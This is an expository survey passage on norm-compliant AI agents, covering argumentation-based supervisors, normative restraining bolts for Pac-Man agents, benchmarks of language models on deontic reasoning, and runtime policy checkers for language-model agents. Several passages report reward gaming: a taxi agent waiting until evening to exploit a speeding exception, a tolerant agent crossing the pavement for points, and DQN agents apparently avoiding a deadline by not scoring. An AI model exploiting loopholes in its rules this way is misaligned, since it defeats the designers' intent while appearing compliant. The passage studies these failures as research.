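### What demonstrations leave out

Behaviour is ambiguous evidence about norms, a point Alcaraz (2026) makes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* about a related method that extracts duties from observed behaviour. The method treats both paying for goods in a shop and taking the lift instead of the stairs as duties, although the first follows a norm and the second just saves effort. It also assumes that none of the people it learns from were breaking the rules.

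Fallback duties are especially hard to infer, because a player who never eats a ghost never shows what to do after eating one. Even if the recordings included such cases, the four features used in the Pac-Man experiment could not represent a duty to stand still while eating a ghost, because none of them records whether Pac-Man moved.

A designer who writes explicit norms can state a fallback before anyone needs it. She can also see which norm an action broke and amend the norms directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, for example, adding one permission lifted the ghost ban.

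### Arguments and attacks

Formal argumentation offers a way to keep norms explicit when people disagree about them. In the abstract version that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, the content of the arguments doesn't matter, only which arguments attack which others. One way to find the acceptable arguments is as follows:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
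3. Accept any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeat until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either of them, the grounded extension contains neither. Preferred extensions are defined more permissively, and in this case there are two, each containing one of the arguments.

In Alcaraz's example, one argument is a ban on stopping on the road. A taxi company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the ban, and an argument from the law attacks the company's argument if there is a parking space nearby.

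| Who stops on the road | Accepted arguments | Is the ban in force? |
|---|---|---|
| A private car | The ban | Yes |
| A taxi | "The vehicle is a taxi" | No |
| A taxi near a parking space | "There is a parking space nearby" and the ban | Yes |

Defeasible deontic logic could produce the same verdicts using rules and priorities. The argument graph also records which party contributed each argument.

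### The Jiminy advisor

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) proposed an advisor that represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and builds arguments from them. They named it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law's norms support calling the police, the family's support telling only the parents, and the manufacturer's support protecting its customers' privacy. The teenager could argue that the marijuana is medicinal, but the home's observations contradict this.

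Two preferred extensions remain, one for calling the police and one against. The advisor then compares the values behind them, such as legality, responsibility and privacy. The paper ranks legality first and considers two rules for comparing sets of values. One rule leads to calling the police, while the other leaves a tie. The verdict therefore depends on a ranking and a comparison rule that the stakeholders did not argue about.

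Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, resolve conflicts between stakeholders without a fixed ranking. Their advisor first combines all the stakeholders' arguments and checks whether the conflict disappears. If it doesn't, the advisor combines their norms, so that one party's rule can supply a condition for another's. If this also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation.

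Their example of a smart speaker shows why pooling norms can matter. The manufacturer supplies a constitutive norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. A legal norm requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the European data protection regulation. The company in the example is registered in Norway, so it must comply, but this follows only from the two norms together. That duty conflicts with another of the manufacturer's norms, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission if it detects a serious danger.

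The advisor assesses actions before the agent takes them, as the theorem-prover supervisor does. Alcaraz objects that this requires a lot of computation during use and makes the agent short-sighted. The device must also store the stakeholders' models, which other people could read or alter.

### Judges that give rewards

In an earlier system called AJAR, Alcaraz and his colleagues used arguments to train the agent. Each judge in AJAR is a program responsible for one moral value, with a graph of arguments for and against the agent's conduct. After every action, the judge determines which arguments apply and which of them to accept. In one version, the reward it gives is the number of accepted arguments for the conduct divided by the number accepted for or against it, or ½ if there are none.

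Suppose a judge is responsible for environmental sustainability and the only applicable argument is that gas emissions are high. The reward is then 0. If the appliance is rarely switched on, a neutral argument based on that fact defeats the first one, and the reward rises to ½.

AJAR combines the judges' rewards with the reward for the task, so an agent can make up for poor conduct by doing its task well. Alcaraz accepts this trade-off for moral values but not for norms. AJAR also assigns each value to a single judge, so one judge's arguments never counter another's.

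### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's 2026 system, π-NoCCHIO, combines Jiminy's stakeholders, AJAR's judging after the event and Neufeld's norm-guided learning. The designer supplies the norms, a procedure for turning states into facts, and a ranking of the stakeholders. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a model that specifies which facts support which arguments and which arguments attack each other. After each action, the supervisor does the following for every norm:

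1. It collects the arguments that the avatars can build from the present facts.
2. It merges them into one graph and computes the grounded extension. If mutual attacks leave the norm undecided, it uses the ranking of stakeholders to break the tie.
3. It reports a violation if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied.

As in norm-guided learning, the agent prioritises avoiding violations over its task. After training, the designer can remove the avatars to keep the stakeholders' reasoning private, and reconnect them if an accident needs investigating.

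Writing the graphs by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm called ARIA, which uses records of behaviour to learn when a norm does not apply and expresses these exceptions as an argument graph. The norm itself must come from elsewhere, such as one of the many existing methods for detecting norms in behaviour or documents. Alcaraz tested ARIA on standard classification datasets, separately from the learning agent, so the tests do not measure how well the complete pipeline works.

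The agent's own tests involve a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, though the bans on speeding and stopping have exceptions. The taxi can collect a passenger on the road or, for 5 points less, at a parking spot. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, it scored 77 points without a violation, out of a possible 79 for a compliant taxi. It lost the other two points because it could not tell exactly when the time of day would change.

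In a second version, waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, and the taxi achieved the best compliant score of 140.5 by waiting until evening, when an exception for late journeys allowed it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and treats it as a separate problem, with its own proposed remedies. The target score already includes points gained this way, because half-points can arise only from driving fast with a passenger. A perfect score in this test therefore does not show that the taxi used the exception as intended.

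In a third version, a simulated operator sometimes cancelled the exception to the speed limit, and the taxi adapted. In a fourth, Alcaraz compared the strict agent with one that could tolerate a single violation. The tolerant agent took a short cut across the pavement and earned more.

These tests compare two ways of selecting actions within the same system, not argumentation with an ordinary norm base, so they don't show that argumentation improves compliance. Writing a suitable graph is harder than evaluating it. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since finding the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments took about 6 milliseconds.

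### Learning reasons from a judge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, also filter actions, but their agent acquires its norms gradually. They use a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which each rule links a reason to a type of action, and some rules take priority over others. Their example is an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If someone is on the bridge, the agent should wait, because otherwise it would push them into the water. If someone is drowning, it should rescue them, and this takes priority over waiting when it can't do both.

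A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, corrects the agent by naming the action it should have taken and the reason. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the agent adds that reason as a rule and ranks it above the rules it has just followed. Suppose the agent has learned to wait for people on the bridge, and it waits while someone else drowns. The judge objects that it should have attempted a rescue because a person was drowning. The agent then ranks the rule to rescue a drowning person above the rule to wait.

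With this method, the designer does not have to write a full norm base in advance, but the agent learns a reason only after acting against it. The judge also has to be consistent, because if the judge later reverses the verdict in the same dilemma, the published update ranks each rule above the other, and Horty's logic requires an order without cycles. If the rules leave several incompatible sets of duties, the agent picks one at random.

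The 2025 algorithm uses a separate policy for moral goals such as rescuing someone, which may take many steps. It uses a filter for other duties. The 2024 paper presents the formal design and leaves its evaluation to later work.

### Who decides which arguments count

All stakeholders can contribute arguments in π-NoCCHIO, but their influence is unequal because a stakeholder that fails to anticipate an argument loses to it. The ranking of stakeholders matters only when arguments attack each other. For example, a taxi company could add an argument attacking the speed limit on the grounds that its customer is in a hurry. If no other avatar has a reply, the speed limit no longer applies, even if the law ranks above the company.

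The order in which parties submit their norms matters for the same reason. Liao and colleagues warned in 2018 that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may gain an unfair advantage. They expected certification authorities to set the order of values for many systems, while users might set it for devices that can do little harm. Their 2023 proposal opens the norms to public scrutiny, but somebody still has to write the rules of precedence that apply when arguments don't settle a conflict. Alcaraz adds that disclosure may make stakeholders reluctant to take part, because a manufacturer's arguments can reveal how its product works and give others material to use against the manufacturer.

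### Fallback duties remain untested

None of the experiments described here includes a contrary-to-duty obligation. Liao and colleagues distinguish such obligations from the dilemmas their advisor resolves. They suggest filtering out a violated duty when deciding what to do next, as constrained input/output logic does, even though the duty remains in force.

π-NoCCHIO could probably represent the pacifist merchant's norms, because it judges each norm separately and adds up the violations. But the author of the graph must not let the duty to unload attack the ban on danger. Otherwise the fallback would become an exception, and the merchant could enter dangerous cells without committing a violation.

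The bridge example comes close to a contrary-to-duty case. An agent that pushes someone into the water has violated its duty to wait, and it must then rescue that person. However, the rescue rule applies whenever someone is drowning, so it applies equally to an agent that did nothing wrong. A duty that applies only to the agent at fault would need a label that records who caused the fall.

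## Neural-network agents: what the larger tests show

Most of the agents described so far store a separate Q-value for each action in each state, or estimate it as a weighted sum of a few features. In July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues presented agents that use neural networks instead and learn under normative restraining bolts. They tested the agents in Pac-Man under norms that include an exception, a deadline, a conflict and a contrary-to-duty obligation. As far as they know, no earlier deep-learning method could handle explicit norms with these complications.

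### Why a table is not enough

The maze in these experiments has 55 food pellets, each of which Pac-Man has either eaten or not. That allows 2⁵⁵ combinations, about 36 quadrillion, before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. Many can't occur in play, but an agent could visit only a tiny fraction of the rest. A table requires these visits because its entry for one state provides no information about any other, even one that differs by a single pellet. Each norm makes the table larger still, because its automaton multiplies the number of states.

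A neural network computes its output from a description of the state, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Neufeld and colleagues describe each state with 83 features, such as the location of the nearest food, the positions of the ghosts and the score. They add one input for each state of each automaton, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Suppose Pac-Man has a duty to eat a ghost before a deadline, and the automaton's three states are "not in force", "pending" and "violated". The inputs (0, 1, 0) mean that Pac-Man still has to eat a ghost. Ten norms with three-state automata add only 30 inputs, although the network still has to learn how the norms interact.

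The bolt still changes only the reward, so it works with standard learning algorithms. But the standard software libraries don't support several objectives at once, so the researchers returned to a single combined reward. The designer therefore has to retrain the agent to suspend a norm, whereas in the 2025 version setting the norm's weight to zero was enough.

### DQN and PPO

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a description of a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The learning target is the same as in tabular Q-learning. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to their targets. Successive moments in a game are very similar, which can make learning unstable, so the algorithm stores recent steps in memory and trains on random samples of them.

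Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. It also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising an action's probability from 50% brings no further gain past 60%.

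### Six norm bases

The researchers built six norm bases from four norms. The vegan ban on eating ghosts and the permission to eat the blue one appeared in earlier experiments. The "hungry" norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The "penalty" norm obliges it to stop for a turn after it eats a ghost.

| Norm base | Ban on eating ghosts | Permission for blue | Duty to eat a ghost early | Duty to stop after eating |
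|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Yes | | | |
| Vegetarian | Yes | Yes | | |
| Hungry | | | Yes | |
| Hungry vegan | Yes | | Yes | |
| Hungry vegetarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

A hungry vegan that reaches 100 points must have broken at least one of its norms. The duty to eat early has the higher priority, so the agent should eat one ghost at the start and none after that. A hungry vegetarian can avoid the conflict by eating the blue ghost.

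The duty to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A well-trained vegan agent eats so few ghosts that this fallback would hardly ever apply. Combining it with the hungry norm makes it apply more often.

### Searching for the penalties

Before searching for penalties, the researchers tested DQN and PPO with hand-picked penalties to see how much training each norm base needed. DQN learned the vegan norm in 2.5 million steps. PPO needed 20 million steps for the hungry vegan norms, and DQN did much worse on them with the same amount of training.

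The researchers then searched for penalties using the looser scoring formula, which allows trade-offs between norms, with its strictness b set to 10. For each norm base, an optimisation program tried 100 sets of penalties, each penalty between 50 and 5,000 points. The researchers trained five agents on each set and scored each agent over 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search for one norm base with training runs of that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

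The search arrived at a penalty of 1,637 points for the vegan norm, where results level off once the penalty is large enough. The size of the penalty matters more when norms conflict. When the hungry vegan's penalty for eating ghosts was too high, the agent more often failed to eat a ghost early, so a designer can't just make every penalty very large.

The researchers tested the choice of b on the hungry vegetarian norms by rescoring the agents they had already trained. As b rose, the formula selected agents that obeyed the higher-ranked duty to eat early slightly more often but ate many more forbidden ghosts, so a looser ranking gave better results overall. These two norms don't strictly conflict, since eating a blue ghost in time satisfies both. The trade-off comes from imperfect learning, which suggests that a strict ranking can worsen results even without a real dilemma.

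The search did not always find the best penalties. With an alternative set, the hungry vegetarian DQN agents failed to eat a ghost in time in 7.8% of games, down from 17.3%, and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game, down from 0.21. Their average score was only 3% lower, so the alternative set was clearly better by the formula used in the search. Five agents per trial may be too few to separate good penalties from lucky training runs.

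### Results

For the final tests, the researchers trained 20 new agents for each combination of norms and algorithm, and each agent played 10,000 games. In the table, "forbidden ghost" means only an orange ghost under the two vegetarian norm bases, and any ghost otherwise.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games in which Pac-Man failed to eat a ghost in time | Games won | Average score |
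|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 64.7% | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 72.7% | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | | 87.7% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | | 12.1% | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | | 5.6% | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 0.093 | 40.6% | 18.1% | 44 |
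| Hungry vegan | PPO | 1.032 | 3.6% | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 0.206 | 17.3% | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 0.400 | 4.8% | 86.4% | 1,194 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | DQN | 0.860 | 11.9% | 77.4% | 856 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | PPO | 1.099 | 3.3% | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Agents without norms ate close to the maximum of four ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm, DQN agents ate about one ghost every 110 games and PPO agents about one every 210. Their scores fell by more than 600 points, but the best score without eating ghosts is only about 995. Both also won more games than they did without the norm, probably because hunting ghosts is risky.

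Under the vegetarian norms, which permit eating blue ghosts, the DQN agents ate 1.90 of them a game, slightly more than without norms, while the PPO agents ate only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues think the features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. The PPO agents therefore committed fewer violations partly because they avoided ghosts they were allowed to eat.

The hungry vegan PPO agents behaved almost as intended. They ate about one ghost a game, which they had to do to obey the higher-ranked duty. In 5.6% of games they ate more than one, and in 1.6% they ate a ghost after missing the deadline.

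The DQN agents failed badly. They missed the deadline in 40.6% of games and ate only 0.093 ghosts a game, so they can have fulfilled the duty in at most 9.3%. In the remaining half of the games, Pac-Man must never have reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived and the agent broke neither norm. Large penalties on both sides of a conflict may encourage the agent to stop scoring before it reaches 100 points.

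This failure was probably due in large part to the penalties, so it doesn't prove that DQN can't handle conflicts. The researchers had chosen the penalties for these norms using PPO and then reused them for DQN. When they added the duty to stop and searched for new penalties, again using PPO, DQN's win rate rose from 18% to 77%, although the conflict was the same and an extra duty doesn't make the game easier.

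### The duty to stop

Without norms, DQN agents ate 3.71 ghosts a game and failed to stop afterwards 3.43 times. Under the last norm base, they ate 0.86 and always stopped. PPO agents failed to stop 0.0032 times a game. The paper reports this as 0.08% of all possible occasions, counting four per game, but PPO agents ate only about 1.1 ghosts a game, so they failed to stop on about 0.3% of the occasions that arose.

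This is much stronger evidence than the earlier Pac-Man tests of a fallback, which used a single recorded position or a short corridor. It shows that separate penalties can train a neural network to obey a fallback duty in a game with chance events, while limiting how often it violates the primary duty.

However, the fallback duty is easy to follow. Pac-Man loses one point and a little time by stopping for a turn, whereas the pacifist merchant has to give up its goods. Pac-Man stops after eating the ghost, so the duty is more like apologizing for a broken promise than like Forrester's gentle murder. The 2022 version, in which Pac-Man had to stand still while eating, was closer to Forrester's case.

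### Learning from images

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. They shrank each image, converted it to greyscale and combined two consecutive frames so that the network could detect movement. Image-processing layers extracted features from the frames, and the researchers added the automaton states to those features.

| Norms in force | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games in which Pac-Man failed to eat a ghost in time | Games won | Average score |
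|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 71.4% | 83.8% | 1,497 |
| Vegan | 0.0009 | | 88.1% | 837 |
| Vegetarian | 0.101 | | 89.8% | 1,176 |
| Hungry | | 13.9% | 65.2% | 1,260 |

The vegan agents did even better than those with the 83 features. The vegetarian agents ate about twice as many forbidden ghosts as before, because scared ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to distinguish. Results under the hungry norm varied, but the best agent missed the deadline in only 7.4% of games and won 85.8%.

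Training failed for the three norm bases that combine the hungry norm with the ban on eating ghosts, so there are no image-based results for the conflict or the contrary-to-duty obligation. The penalty for failing to eat a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, while the penalty for eating one is immediate. The researchers think the network couldn't connect the delayed penalty with its cause. They suggest intermediate rewards, but these would need adapting to norms.

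Even in the successful cases, the game supplied the labels that drive the automata, so the agents didn't have to recognise violations in the images. If a program had to extract the labels from images, each mistake could cause an undeserved penalty or a missed one.

### Comparing systems

The paper compares its feature-based agents with policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which trains a network on such fixes. Both systems use planners, and the paper takes their results from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues.

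| System | Norms | Games won | Average score | Forbidden ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | Vegan | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | Vegan | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | Vegetarian | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | Vegetarian | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
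| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

The restraining bolts were clearly better on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, OFTEN-DEEPRL ate fewer forbidden ghosts than DQN and scored higher than PPO, so no system was best at everything. The agents with restraining bolts also trained on more game steps, although planning makes each step of the other methods much slower.

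Comparisons with older experiments are less reliable, as the conditions show:

| System | Maze | Ghosts per game without norms | Ghosts per game under the vegan norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor (2022) | Full size, two ghosts | 1.74 | 0.043 |
| Norm-guided learning (2022) | Full size, two ghosts | 1.67 | 0.034 |
| Neural network of Schiehl (2023) | Small, one ghost | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Policy fixes of Adam and Eiter, six steps ahead (2025) | Large, four ghosts | 2.28 | 0.03 |
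| Restraining bolt, PPO (2026) | 5 by 18 cells, two ghosts | 3.64 | 0.005 |

Most figures in the last column are meaningful only beside others from the same study, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some mazes trap Pac-Man between ghosts more often than others, and an agent that hunts ghosts eagerly is harder to restrain. Training ranged from a few hundred games to millions of steps, and the top scores differ too. For policy fixes in a two-ghost maze, Adam and Eiter reported about 0.02 forbidden ghosts eaten per game when planning six steps ahead, but the figure in the 2026 comparison is 0.19.

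### Language models and deontic inference

All of these agents need somebody to formalise their norms. A language model can read norms in ordinary English, and researchers have tested how well such models reason about them.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on simple deontic inferences. GPT-4o, the best, answered 84% correctly without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern. Most models had trouble inferring that an obligatory act is permitted, although they accepted the logically equivalent inference that an act that isn't permitted isn't obligatory. The wording explains some errors. GPT-4o denied that "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health", which is a reasonable answer given the word "choose". The models also tended to accept the inference behind Ross's paradox,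 from a duty to tell the truth to a duty to tell the truth or lie.

More recent models make few mistakes with a single rule. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (March 2026) gave models a classic psychological test, which is to pick the cases that could reveal a violation. For the rule "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right picks are the case with blood and the case without gloves. The open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B scored between 98.8% and 100% on such rules, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 17.5% when given no examples. Every model did better with duties than with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, as people do.

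Long bodies of rules are harder. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing. On 35 hard tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, by translating the statute and the facts into a program. GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% the same way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2% by answering directly. With so few cases, the margins of error are about 15 percentage points.

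Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant provisions. In June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues let models search the statute with ordinary file tools instead of reading it all at once (*DAR*). GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, but the weaker Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%.

The most recent of these tests, *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), also covers exceptions and rules that override others. It spreads the facts of each case over several files, and models must find and apply the right rules. GPT-6.1-Sol was the best of 11 models, scoring 55.3% overall, 86% on tax and 25% on rules for database software. Supplying the relevant rules raised its overall score only to 60.4%, so finding them was not the main obstacle. The researchers did not test any Claude model or GPT-6-Astra, which they used to build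 the tasks, so stronger systems may do better.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in an invented spacecraft code and failed the other seven in all ten repetitions. By April, most of those errors had disappeared without any announced change of version. The three work for a company that sells a rule engine. The engine got every case right, but this shows only that it follows the rules as encoded. Still, unannounced changes in behaviour are a problem for anyone certifying a system, and a fixed norm base avoids them.

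None of these tests has a separate category for contrary-to-duty obligations, so they provide little evidence about how language models handle them. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) comes closest. It used GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model to translate 103 short arguments into logic for a theorem prover to check. Two of the four logics it tested can express contrary-to-duty obligations, one by ranking worlds and the other using Carmo and Jones's system. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, producing a valid explanation in 77.7% of cases. The dataset doesn't single out contrary-to-duty arguments, so this result is no reason to prefer standard deontic logic for them.

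### Supervisors for language-model agents

Designers have also begun to constrain language-model agents with explicit norms. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against a policy, much as the normative supervisor does. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's computer but must then notify the head of information security. The program allows the installation and informs the agent of the duty when it returns the result. Because the installation was permitted, the duty to notify is not a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when an agent does something forbidden.

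*Springdrift* (2026) ranks norms on 14 levels, with ethical norms at the top, legal ones below them and aesthetic ones at the bottom. In the worked example, a user asks the agent to send an unreviewed report to a client, and the program compares the norms behind the request with the agent's own. A legal requirement outranks the user's professional one, so the program returns the verdict "prohibited".

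Adding a module for norms does not ensure that a language model follows them. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested several such modules on norms about how to write, such as inserting an emoji or replacing a word with an invented one. Performance was poor overall and varied widely between kinds of norm, even with frontier-level models.

Language models may be more useful for drafting a norm base. In *PolicyKG* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B sorted 443 rules from an institution's policies by deontic type with 86.9% accuracy. It put about 58 rules in the wrong category, so a person would have to check the result before a supervisor could rely on it.
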